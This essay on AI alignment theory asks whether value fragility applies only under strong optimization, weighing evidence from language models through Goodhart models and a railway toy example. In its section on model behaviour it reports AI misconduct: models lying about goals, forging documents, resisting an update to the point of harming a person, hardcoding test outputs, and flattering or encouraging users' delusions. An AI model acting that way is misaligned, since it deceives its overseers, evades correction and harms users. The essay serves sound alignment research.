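# Does value fragility apply only under strong optimization? A reply to the evidence from language models

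## What is value fragility, and why do language models seem to count against it?

Value fragility is the claim that optimizing the world for slightly wrong values produces an outcome that is nearly worthless by the right ones. If so, an AI that shared nine tenths of what people care about, and had the power to shape the future, might produce almost nothing good. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the claim in 2009, and it became one of the standard reasons for thinking that advanced AI would be hard to make safe. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made the claim look doubtful, because they learned human values imperfectly, from text and from people's ratings of their answers, yet behave acceptably most of the time.

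A value function assigns every possible outcome a number for how good it is (much of the literature says "utility function"). Nobody has written down the human value function, so engineers work with a proxy, a measurable or learned objective that stands in for what they really want. Optimization means searching for outcomes that score highly on some function and bringing them about. Optimization pressure is how far a process moves outcomes away from what would have happened anyway and towards those that score highest.

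Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) argues that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", using a parable about a proxy that is optimized very hard. Someone in a wheelchair watches a building burn with their mother inside. They own an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, so the owner defines the goal as distance between the mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Distance was a reasonable proxy, since people who get further from a fire are usually safer, but the pump searches every path that physics allows, including paths no rescuer would think of. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

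A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which teaches it a lot about what people approve of and condemn. Developers then usually train it on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. That score is a proxy, as distance was in the parable. So every chatbot built this way tests, on a small scale, what happens when someone optimizes for approximately right values.

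### The claim of 2009

Yudkowsky's main thesis in *Value is Fragile* (2009) is that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human morals and "metamorals", the standards by which people revise their morals.

Value fragility can mean two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that an AI with goals unrelated to ours would leave nothing that people value. An example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. This claim doesn't depend on value being fragile. The stronger claim is that an AI whose values nearly matched ours could also leave nothing of value: "A single blow and all value shatters." Yudkowsky immediately added that not every possible blow would do this, but more than one would. Language models bear on the stronger claim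 because their values are plainly related to ours.

His best-known example is boredom. A mind with all human values except the dislike of repetition would find one superb experience and replay it forever.

A toy calculation shows how such a small omission could lead to such a large loss of value. Suppose the future has room for a million experiences. By human values, an experience is worth its quality the first time and nothing when repeated, which is a crude stand-in for boredom. The altered mind uses the same scores without the penalty for repetition, so it makes a million copies of the best possible experience, which has a quality of 10. It values the result at 10 million, but by human values the result is worth only 10. A million different experiences with an average quality of 6 would have been worth 6 million.

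The boredom example works only if people regard endless repetition as close to worthless. If repeats kept half their worth, the repetitive future would be worth about 5 million, which is a loss but not a ruinous one. The example also depends on scale, because the altered mind does its damage only by making a million copies. If it had to choose between two ordinary evenings out, its preferences would mostly agree with anyone else's.

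Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind might not see its own dullness as a mistake. He draws on a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, which concerns how long to keep trying new options before settling on the best one found. An efficient agent explores only as long as doing so serves its goals, then exploits what it has found. Humans also want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, a quirk that evolution happened to leave in us. A mind without this desire would see no reason to acquire it, because it would judge any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already had.

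Yudkowsky gave two further cases. A mind might value the feeling of discovery or love without caring whether anything had been discovered or anyone loved. Or it might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he admitted he did not know whether that was possible. He offered these as thought experiments. He said the full defence rested on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, and he did not try to summarize it.

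### Complexity, difficulty and fragility

People often confuse value fragility with the related claims that human values are complex and that they are hard to specify or learn. Much of the disagreement over language models comes from this confusion.

To say that human values are complex is to say that no short computer program captures them. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. In *Complexity of value* (2016), Yudkowsky appeals to the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, which do not obviously reduce to one another. He also argues that there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings of data, so almost no string of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990. But this applies to strings picked at random,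 and evolution and culture produced human values by processes with a good deal of structure, so the argument establishes only a presumption that values are complex.

Difficulty is the claim that it is hard to get values into a form a machine can use, and it does not follow from complexity. A network can learn to recognize cats in photographs from examples, even though no programmer can write down a rule for doing so. Yudkowsky worried that if a machine learned values this way, the examples might not contain every distinction that matters. If a complete specification took 1,000 bytes, the training data might determine 950 of them and leave 50 undetermined.

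Fragility is the claim that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value. Yudkowsky suggests this could happen if the AI grasped every part of a good life except that somebody must be conscious to live it. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, lists complexity and fragility as separate theses and illustrates fragility with a telephone number. Dialling nine of Yudkowsky's ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to him.

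The telephone number is a good illustration because it is neither complex nor difficult. A child can memorize its ten digits, but one wrong digit makes it useless. An encyclopedia is enormously complex, yet a copy missing a twentieth of its articles is still about as useful as a complete one. Knowing how long a description of human values would be, or how easy they are to learn, is therefore not enough to determine whether they resemble the telephone number or the encyclopedia.

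### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

The best-known attempt to use language models as evidence on these matters is Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). It is mainly about difficulty and addresses fragility only indirectly.

Barnett begins by conceding that nobody at MIRI expected advanced AI to remain ignorant of human values. He attributes to MIRI a different worry, about value identification: "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes." Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about,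 and he thought the scene was a fairly realistic picture of AI.

Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from identifying them, because a machine that understands them might lie about them or stay silent. Identification requires a function that people can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and transparently outputs how good it is.

He then argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, came close to supplying one. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even where their literal words allowed something else. It could tell good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an average person, and it did so in plain text that anyone could inspect. Barnett expected later models, able to handle images and other media, to do well enough that engineers could query them and treat the answers as an adequate human value function.

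Barnett counts a specification of human values as adequate if it matches the judgement of an ordinary human. He defends this standard with Yudkowsky's own parable of the burning building, where the missing information lies in the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary person already has in their head. Yudkowsky has also said that he is not asking for perfect alignment, only for an AI that almost certainly does not kill everyone. From these points Barnett concludes that specifying values turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI should therefore think alignment is somewhat easier. He does not conclude that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that alignment is easy.

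If value fragility is true, the weakness in Barnett's argument is his choice of standard. A function that matches ordinary human judgement on the cases people have thought to ask about could still have 50 bytes wrong, and everyday questions would not reveal which ones. Barnett would still be right that values are easier to specify than expected, but wrong to call the result good enough for a powerful machine to maximize.

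Another objection, raised in the discussion under his essay, is that phoning a stranger to ask what is good also yields a legible human-level value function, yet the telephone did not solve alignment. This comparison understates the models' usefulness, because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing of the situation, whereas a system could consult a language model at every step of its reasoning. But the objection does establish that human-level moral answers help only if something can make a far more capable system act on them.

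A year later, Barnett restated his point in a way that bears more directly on fragility. He recalled that around 2015, many writers on AI safety pictured a machine that would pursue a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme. Language models do not behave like that, and usually carry out instructions as the user intended. His argument is that these systems act on values that are only approximate, and the results are not disastrous.

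### How well the models behave

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even critics like Yudkowsky and Soares describe current models as helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. They dispute what this shows, because an AI that truly aims to help would look the same in typical conditions as an AI with stranger aims that happen to coincide with helping. They therefore examine how models behave in untypical conditions.

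They list many examples. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-propagating malware. In a scenario Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks, sometimes by returning the values a test expected instead of writing a program that worked in general. xAI's Grok produced antisemitic tirades. ChatGPT became extravagantly flattering after an update, and it and other chatbots encouraged some users' delusions.

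These cases come from people with a thesis to defend, and a list of failures doesn't show how often models fail. Several arose in tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic found extreme actions rare and hard to elicit in the finished version of Opus 4, though more common than in its earlier models. The list does show that the models have not learned human values exactly, but that also makes their usual good conduct relevant to fragility, since flawless models could not show how much harm small errors do. These flawed models usually give useful answers and occasionally bad ones, some of them very harmful to the person concerned. Their errors therefore look more like mistakes in an encyclopedia than a wrong digit in a telephone number.

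### Knowing values and caring about them

Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger have a reply that does not mention fragility. They say the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. An AI cares about human values in this sense if those values steer its choice of actions, whether or not it feels anything. It could understand them without caring, just as a con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and use that knowledge for other purposes.

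In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to prevent a misreading. He wrote that the parable is about the complexity of what one must get a superintelligence to want, and was never about what a superintelligence would fail to predict. In a remark that Barnett quotes, Soares said that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that choosing the target is a smaller part.

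The MIRI side of the discussion argued that caring is much harder to instill than knowledge because experience corrects false beliefs but not wrong preferences. An AI with false beliefs about astronomy will make bad predictions, and training will tend to fix them, but an AI indifferent to human welfare can do astronomy as well as any other. An obvious reply is that developers can correct the preferences themselves. If half of the training examples reward decent conduct, then training penalizes indecent conduct as much as a false belief. That seems right but limited, because training can only reward conduct that somebody can observe and judge, and an AI that behaved well for ulterior reasons would receive the same rewards.

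The delusion cases are the strongest evidence Yudkowsky and Soares have. When asked in the abstract, the models answer that encouraging someone's psychosis is harmful, but they have done it hours into conversations with vulnerable people. So the knowledge was in the system but did not govern the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is a more mundane explanation, that the model loses access in one context to what it can readily state in another. On either explanation, a good score on ethical questions is a poor guide to how a model will behave late in a long conversation.

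Soares has also said that he expected the good scores. As he remembers it, in late 2021 or early 2022 some people from OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic, proposed testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions, and he predicted that these would prove no harder than other questions. He therefore considers GPT-4's success unsurprising and, for that reason, weak evidence. He hedges this recollection, and the conversation was private. It also took place after the release of GPT-3, the 2020 model that had already led many people to revise their expectations, whereas Barnett was asking about views formed years before. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such command of language so early.

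Barnett's account of the history is more accurate. Yudkowsky listed among the foreseen difficulties that complex values "may be hard to learn even by induction", which concerns specifying and learning values as well as motivating a machine. MIRI's distinction still holds, because a model can give good moral advice without being an agent that follows it, but Barnett never denied this.

However, the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them does little to support value fragility. Suppose an AI knows human values perfectly but pursues something unrelated. The future goes badly, but it would go just as badly if small errors in those values did little harm, because the AI was not aiming near them. Now suppose an AI sincerely pursues the values it has learned, which are slightly off. MIRI's reply gives no reason to worry about this AI, but if value fragility is true, the result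 would be a disaster.

Today's imperfect models do so little damage that a defender of fragility needs another reply about the second machine. The usual answer is that these models optimize too weakly for their errors to matter. A chatbot that answers questions cannot fill the future with copies of anything. This suggests a narrower thesis, the restricted claim, which asserts value fragility only for strong optimization and does not predict failure under weak optimization. Strong optimization here means the kind that reaches outcomes very rare or absent in ordinary behaviour. The restricted claim could be true even of an AI that cares wholeheartedly about what it has learned, and it could be false even if getting an AI to care is as hard as MIRI believes.

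Yudkowsky and Soares use both replies, sometimes in a single sentence, as when they warn that most goals behind friendly role-play would turn out badly once an AI "goes hard" on pursuing them. Testing the claim about hidden goals requires evidence of what drives these systems. We would also need to know what happens to approximate values as optimization pressure rises, and the good behaviour of chatbots under low pressure cannot show that by itself. Even MIRI described success as more like clearing a threshold than like gaining value ten per cent at a time, which implies that some imperfect values would be good enough. Nobody has said where the threshold lies, so we don't know how close to right learned values must be, or under how much pressure.

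## What does the reply from weak optimization say, and who gives it?

People who give the reply from weak optimization argue that language models behave acceptably because nothing optimizes strongly for their slightly wrong values. The clearest exchange about this, in 2022, concerned computer-generated faces.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed weaknesses in the usual argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. She observed that human faces could be called fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But networks that learn to draw faces from photographs don't leave out the nose. Her examples came from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows realistic portraits of imaginary people. If a network can learn something as intricate as a face without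 dropping an essential part, perhaps it can learn human values too.

Nate Soares of MIRI answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He meant that a network can draw good faces without searching for the image that scores highest as a face. An AI that reshaped the world according to learned values would be searching for the highest score.

### The dispute over faces

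The website uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is a real photograph or a generated one. The website feeds new random numbers to the trained generator and displays the resulting image. It never searches for the image that the discriminator would rate highest, so visitors see typical faces.

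One reader thought the network had already passed Soares's test. The random numbers are most likely to lie near zero, so setting them all to zero gives the most probable input, and with a network called StyleGAN2-ADA the result was an ordinary human face. (Another reader noted that the most probable input needn't produce the most probable image, but expected a normal face either way.)

A defender of Soares replied that probability was the wrong thing to maximize. The most probable essay is a single word or, if the calculation corrects for length, one word repeated over and over. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a measure of quality that is still accurate for the essay that scores highest. Similarly, an AI choosing between futures would pick the one that ranked highest by its values, however unusual.

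Several participants predicted that a search for the discriminator's favourite image would produce something horrifying, though one of them admitted not having tried it. DeepDream, an older program that alters a picture step by step to increase a network's response to it, had already produced nightmarish results. Even the most persistent critic of Soares agreed that maximizing a face score alone works badly, but said his opponents were describing a search that nobody runs unless they want something horrible.

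The critic had a point about how image generators developed. Diffusion models, which had largely replaced the older design, start from random noise and remove it in small steps, and a second network can steer the result towards a description. Such a system draws an image x with probability roughly proportional to p(x) × p(y|x)^w, where p(x) is how common the image is, p(y|x) is how confidently the second network matches it to the description y, and w is a weight that the user sets. At w = 0 the description has no effect. At a very high w the system searches for the image that the second network matches most confidently to the description. The critic reported that in planning systems of this type, a higher weight gives plans that score better but look less realistic. Engineers can choose a moderate weight, and they do so for image generators.

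It is harder to say whether a moderate setting would also work for an AI that plans. The defender of Soares argued that a moderate setting gives up some quality in exchange for typicality, and that little is lost with faces because people want typical faces. But a planner that stays close to what people have done before can't do anything very new, and most good futures would probably look strange to us. As a test, the defender predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce weird faces, or none, when steered towards them. The critic replied that people plan for strange futures without much trouble, and that a model could gradually move beyond past examples by retraining on its own results. Neither had measured how much novelty a cautious planner has to give up.

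One commenter raised a separate doubt, about whether any mind behaves as Soares's remark assumes. People can recognize a potential friend, the commenter wrote, but they don't look for whatever would trigger that recognition most strongly. Perhaps a very capable AI would use its concepts the same way. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, because people do sometimes make things, such as candy, that trigger their tastes more strongly than anything in nature.

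Grace's narrower point still holds. Yudkowsky's cases from 2009 each delete one component of human values, such as the dislike of repetition, and keep the rest. Generated faces with noses are evidence that learning from examples rarely leaves out a component like this. Soares's remark is consistent with that. He was asking what happens when something searches for the highest score that a learned standard will give. A standard can include every important part and still give its highest score to something absurd.

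Other critics of the analogy raised two objections that have little to do with optimization. The first is that people can check a picture of a face at a glance but can't reliably check whether a complicated plan will turn out well. The second is that if a face generator produces one grotesque face in a million, its owners lose nothing and can correct it, but one such mistake by an AI in charge of something dangerous could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to distrust a low average error rate. But they would also apply to a weak optimizer with a dangerous job, so they don't support the claim that strong optimization in particular ruins slightly wrong values.

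The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the same contrast with cats in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He suspects that recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs takes a less accurate concept of a cat than creating the most catlike image possible, because only the second task puts the concept itself under optimization pressure. He notes that it isn't obvious how to test this. An image generator asked for a maximally catlike picture produces quite reasonable cats. He leans towards searching instead for the input that a network most confidently labels "cat", because asking may not reveal that input, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. But nobody knows what such a search would find in a human brain.

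### When every choice is an extreme one

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a newer version of the reply in the online supplement to their book, under the heading *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* They argue that for a superintelligence "practically every choice becomes extreme", because it would have options that no human or AI has had before. They compare this to the food in a modern supermarket, almost all of which is extreme by the standards of our distant ancestors, who had no way of making ice cream.

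The comparison answers the critics who said that nobody needs to search for the maximum. A shopper who buys ice cream has much the same tastes as an ancestor who picked berries and isn't searching any harder, but has different options. If an AI's options changed in this way, telling it to optimize only weakly would not ensure familiar outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an optimizer often pushes the variables it ignores to extreme values.

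Carlsmith finds their scenario plausible but not inevitable. An AI can meet unfamiliar situations because it has become smarter, or because someone has moved it to a new setting without changing its abilities. He suggests that developers could make an AI smarter only while it has no opportunity to seize power, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with more. They could also keep training it on its real work, with other AIs helping to judge the results. If they checked a random sample of its tasks, the AI might be unable to tell which ones were checked, and it would never have to make a large jump to unfamiliar situations.

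That plan depends on someone being able to judge the work of a very capable system, which Carlsmith hopes will be possible. It also deals better with situations developers can foresee than with options the AI invents during a task. Still, he has found a gap in the argument. More intelligence brings more options, but they won't necessarily all be far from anything the AI met in training.

### How different must the values be?

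In informal notes from 2024, Carlsmith had defined value fragility as the claim that "extreme optimization for a slightly-wrong set of values" tends to produce a world with little value by human standards. He wasn't sure that Yudkowsky's original claim required the optimization to be extreme, but he kept the word "extreme" because the applications to AI seemed to involve a great deal of optimization.

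Carlsmith then widened the definition to cover any two slightly different value systems, A and B. If somebody optimizes the future intensely for A, it will be poor by the standards of B, and the reverse should hold. This version isn't limited to machines, so it could apply to two neighbours who disagree slightly about ethics.

A participant in another discussion of Grace's essay proposed a way to put a number on the difference. Suppose your value function is U and somebody else's is V. Find the outcome that U ranks highest and the outcome that V ranks highest, and score both of them by U:

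loss = U(best outcome according to U) − U(best outcome according to V)

The loss depends on which outcomes are available, as one of Carlsmith's pairs of value systems illustrates. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of welfare, and average utilitarians want the highest welfare per person. In a community of ten people whose numbers can't change, the total is always ten times the average, so both groups rank every policy identically and the loss is zero, however hard anyone searches. But if a planner can create people, the choice might be between ten people with a welfare of 8 each and a thousand with 1 each. Total utilitarians prefer the thousand, because the sum is 1,000 rather than 80. For average utilitarians, that outcome is worth 1 when 8 was available, so seven eighths of the value is lost.

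Carlsmith used such pairs to argue that some extremity is necessary for two close value systems to diverge. His example closest to present AI is a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In everyday work it would mostly act as a properly helpful and honest system would. Something has to break the correlation between the two before they diverge, and strong optimization is the obvious candidate. He left open how much optimization is needed for which differences.

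Human values and a paperclip maximizer's goal have so little in common that they conflict even under mild optimization. Carlsmith worries that using paperclips as the standard example of an AI gone wrong makes fragility seem more obvious than it is.

Carlsmith also questioned the usual view that any agent powerful enough to get what it wants will optimize for it to an extreme. Equally powerful agents can want things in different ways. An AI might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a modest amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. It might care only about the near future, or more about how it acts than about what results. There is also a small literature on building systems that deliberately stop short of the maximum. Carlsmith raised the objection that a less optimized world is simply a worse one. It is worse by the optimizer's standards, but that makes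 it worse for everyone else only if those standards are right.

### Three things "strong" can mean

A reviewer of an earlier essay by Grace pointed out that fragility is a measure of sensitivity: how much the final outcome changes when the starting point changes slightly. That depends on the process in between. Writers who say that fragility appears only under strong optimization have at least three different processes in mind: a harder search, wider options, or a changed mind.

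A harder search looks through more candidates from the same source. Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question, a reward model picks the best, and one answer in 10,000 uses a trick to earn a top score without being any good. If the model writes four answers, the chance that one of them uses the trick is about 0.04 per cent. If it writes 100,000, such an answer is almost certain to appear and be picked. The threshold here is a number of candidates, and it depends on how rare the errors are. Researchers can test for it now by increasing the number of candidates and asking people whether the winning answers are really better.

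Wider options may bring new kinds of outcome within reach even if the system searches no harder, as with the ice cream shopper and the planner who gains the power to create people. The threshold is then the arrival of a particular option, and a system might cross it in a single step. Making the system search harder among its old options would give no warning of this. A suitable test would keep the system fixed and add to its powers in a contained setting, for instance by giving it money to spend or control over other programs. But testers can only include options they have thought of, and the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares include technologies that nobody has invented.

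The exchange over faces conflated these two meanings. One could draw a million portraits from the generator and keep the one with the highest face score, which would be a harder search among the same options. The winner might well look normal, since the generator drew every candidate, although one critic guessed that a face or two in a million would come out badly wrong. Or one could search every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which are static and hardly any of which the generator could produce. This second search is likely to end in a nightmarish image, and it differs from the first mainly in the options it includes. Carlsmith likewise combines two changes in describing extreme optimization as searching "much harder over a much larger space".

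A changed mind is one that, after further learning or reflection, wants something else or understands its old wants differently. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that defines lying in terms of one theory of the world, then adopts a deeper theory in which the old definition no longer refers to anything. The economist Robin Hanson treated this kind of change as central in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of the book on his blog Overcoming Bias. In his paraphrase of the book, you can learn little from training an AI about what it will want much later, when it is far more powerful.

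The threshold here is an amount of learning or reflection, and a system could pass it without affecting the outside world. To test for it, one could start several copies of a system with slightly different values, let them learn and reflect for a long time, and see whether their judgements converge or diverge. Measuring how hard a system searches would reveal nothing about this threshold.

In his 2024 notes, Carlsmith rightly separates the question of reflection from fragility. Reflection might lead many slightly different minds to the same values. Small errors from training would then disappear before any extreme optimization began, even if value fragility were true. Or reflection might drive similar minds apart, so that an AI that started with the right values ended with the wrong ones. That would be a serious danger, but it would not show that slightly wrong values are fatal. The restricted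 claim therefore covers harder searches and wider options, but drawing any conclusion from it about what an AI will want after years of learning requires a further argument about how minds develop.

### A miss that isn't close

The 2025 book does not defend the restricted claim at length, and Carlsmith quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky explains why. The book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis", he wrote, because present technology is unlikely to produce "that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, happiness, novelty and honour but not about music or freedom. He expects instead an AI that gets some parts of human values roughly right on its training examples, but whose favourite outcomes beyond those examples are nothing like what its makers hoped for.

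This makes the old thesis less important to his forecast. If current methods miss by a wide margin, it hardly matters whether a narrow miss would also have been fatal. Even if a critic showed that an AI with 95 per cent of human values would create a fairly good future, Yudkowsky could reply that nobody is going to build one. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the book still assumes, less openly than the old argument did, that an AI's motives must be exactly right. For the sake of argument, he accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if pursued hard enough, and he recommends building AIs that follow instructions safely and have no such goals of their own.

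Yudkowsky still needs the reply from weak optimization, however, and in one respect he needs it more. By Carlsmith's reasoning, values as different from ours as maximizing paperclips should cause trouble even when pursued mildly, yet most people who use a chatbot get sensible help from it. So the large error Yudkowsky expects must stay mostly hidden in ordinary use. The system's values would have to agree with ours on familiar cases but differ enormously in the outcomes they rank highest. Such values are close to ours by one measure and far from them by another, and a phrase like "slightly wrong" doesn't specify which measure applies.

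The old thesis would matter again if training improved. Developers who had removed the large errors would want to know whether they could safely ignore the small remaining ones, and they could not learn this from Yudkowsky's remark.

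## Why would strong optimization ruin values that weak optimization leaves intact?

A proxy can track true value well across ordinary outcomes but be very inaccurate for unusual ones. Weak optimization chooses mostly among ordinary outcomes, so the proxy works well. Strong optimization finds whatever scores highest, which may be an unusual outcome whose score far exceeds its true value. AI researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control.

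*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about AI agents, distinguishes extremal Goodhart from a milder problem, regressional Goodhart, which arises whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone has the milder problem. Taller people tend to play better, but the tallest applicants will usually be worse than their height suggests, because some of them are clumsy. A team that knows how strong the correlation is can allow for this. The team would face extremal Goodhart if it could draft anyone in history, because it would pick Robert Wadlow, who was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. Statistics on ordinary players would not have revealed this problem, because they don't cover anyone like him.

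### A railway junction

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues at Dovetail Research, 2026) gives a small example. Two trains approach a junction where an AI controls two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns needlessly (depending on which), and at 0 if both turn and crash. The AI assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1.0.

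One standard way to model optimization, the Boltzmann optimizer, gives each outcome a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(power × agent's value)

At power 0, the probabilities don't change. As the power rises, probability moves towards the outcomes the agent values most. Suppose a crash starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other three outcomes are equally likely. The last column of the table shows what happens if all four outcomes start equally likely instead.

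| Power | Chance of a crash | Expected value to the agent | Expected value to people | Expected value to people, equal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.6% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 4% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The agent misjudges the crash just as badly at power 10 as at power 100. At low power this error hardly matters, because the easiest way for the agent to raise its score is to stop the needless turns, which people want too. By a power of about 25 the needless turns have almost disappeared, and the agent can then raise its score much further only by crashing the trains.

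In this model, as the power rises, expected human value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the human and agent valuations, with each outcome weighted by its current probability. Optimization therefore helps as long as the two valuations agree, on the whole, about the outcomes that are currently likely. They agree at first if the crash is rare, but if all four outcomes start out equally likely, the covariance is negative from the outset and even slight optimization does harm. The covariance starts out positive only if the crash's starting probability is below 19 per cent.

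So weak optimization for slightly wrong values is safe only if the outcomes those values overrate are rare to begin with, which is an unstated condition of the restricted claim.

Rarity doesn't protect people for as long as one might expect. The crash becomes as likely as the best outcome when the power reaches

ln(starting probability of the best outcome ÷ starting probability of the crash) ÷ (agent's value for the crash − agent's value for the best outcome)

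which is about 81 in this case. If the crash started out a thousand times rarer, the figure would be only about 150. Halving the margin by which the agent prefers the crash, from 0.1 to 0.05, would do slightly more good. And if the agent valued the crash at 0.89, it would still be making an enormous mistake, but no amount of optimization would lead to a crash, because going straight would still rank first.

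### When the proxy is true value plus error

The railway example has a single planted mistake, but learned proxies have errors everywhere, large and small, so a statistical model may suit them better. In such a model, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error.

Suppose V and X are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero. If the two curves are equally wide, symmetry gives the answer. Given a score of u, nothing distinguishes V from X, so on average each contributes half. When the widths differ, the probability that V equals v, given the score u, is proportional to

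exp(−v² / 2σ_V²) × exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ_X²)

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations. This is another bell curve, and it is centred where v/σ_V² = (u − v)/σ_X². Solving for v gives

average V at score u = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

Expected true value rises in proportion to the score. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the highest-scoring candidate has an average true value of about 1.8 when chosen from 100 candidates, 2.7 from 10,000 and 3.4 from a million. With a perfect proxy, the averages would be 2.5, 3.9 and 4.9. The error removes about 30 per cent of the gain at every level, but selecting harder always increases the expected true value. This is regressional Goodhart, and it does not support value fragility.

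The result is different if the error is occasionally huge. For example, when V is still normal but X exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, true values above 10 are negligibly rare, while one candidate in a hundred has an error above 10. Almost every candidate that scores above 10 therefore does so because of error. Selection raises the average true value at first, but the benefit disappears as the threshold rises. The average is about 0.8 for candidates scoring above 3, 0.2 for those above 10, and 0.02 for those above 100.

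*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind for language models. When developers train a model on human feedback, they usually penalize it for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new model's outputs, the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. They hope that a model that stays close to the original can't do much to exploit mistakes in the score.

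Kwa and colleagues showed that this hope can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very high score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They take all the outputs that score above some threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Since each of those outputs scores more than t, this adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence it requires shrinks to zero as t grows. With the 1/x² error above, raising the probability of outputs scoring over 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 100 would add about 200 to the average and require a divergence of 0.13. Raising the probability of outputs scoring over a million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 would also add about 200, but require a divergence of less than 0.002.

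If true value is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, a model with a divergence this small can't be much better than the original in true value, however high its score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is too strong, because true value only returns to about where it started. An AI that optimized for such heavy-tailed errors would waste its effort, which is much less bad than ruining everything people care about.

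They also proved that relaxing the penalty raises average true value without limit if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, true value has no upper limit, and the score varies continuously. The same split between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error appears in a cruder model of optimization, which keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold and raises the threshold indefinitely. True value falls back to its ordinary average if the error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stricter sense, and the tail of true value beyond any large value t is thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t. True value grows without limit if the error's tail eventually falls faster than every exponential and true value has a finite average but no upper limit.

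It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true value, V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet the highest scores belong almost entirely to mediocre outputs, because the proxy can overrate only those. The average true value of the selected outputs therefore goes back to zero as selection becomes stricter.

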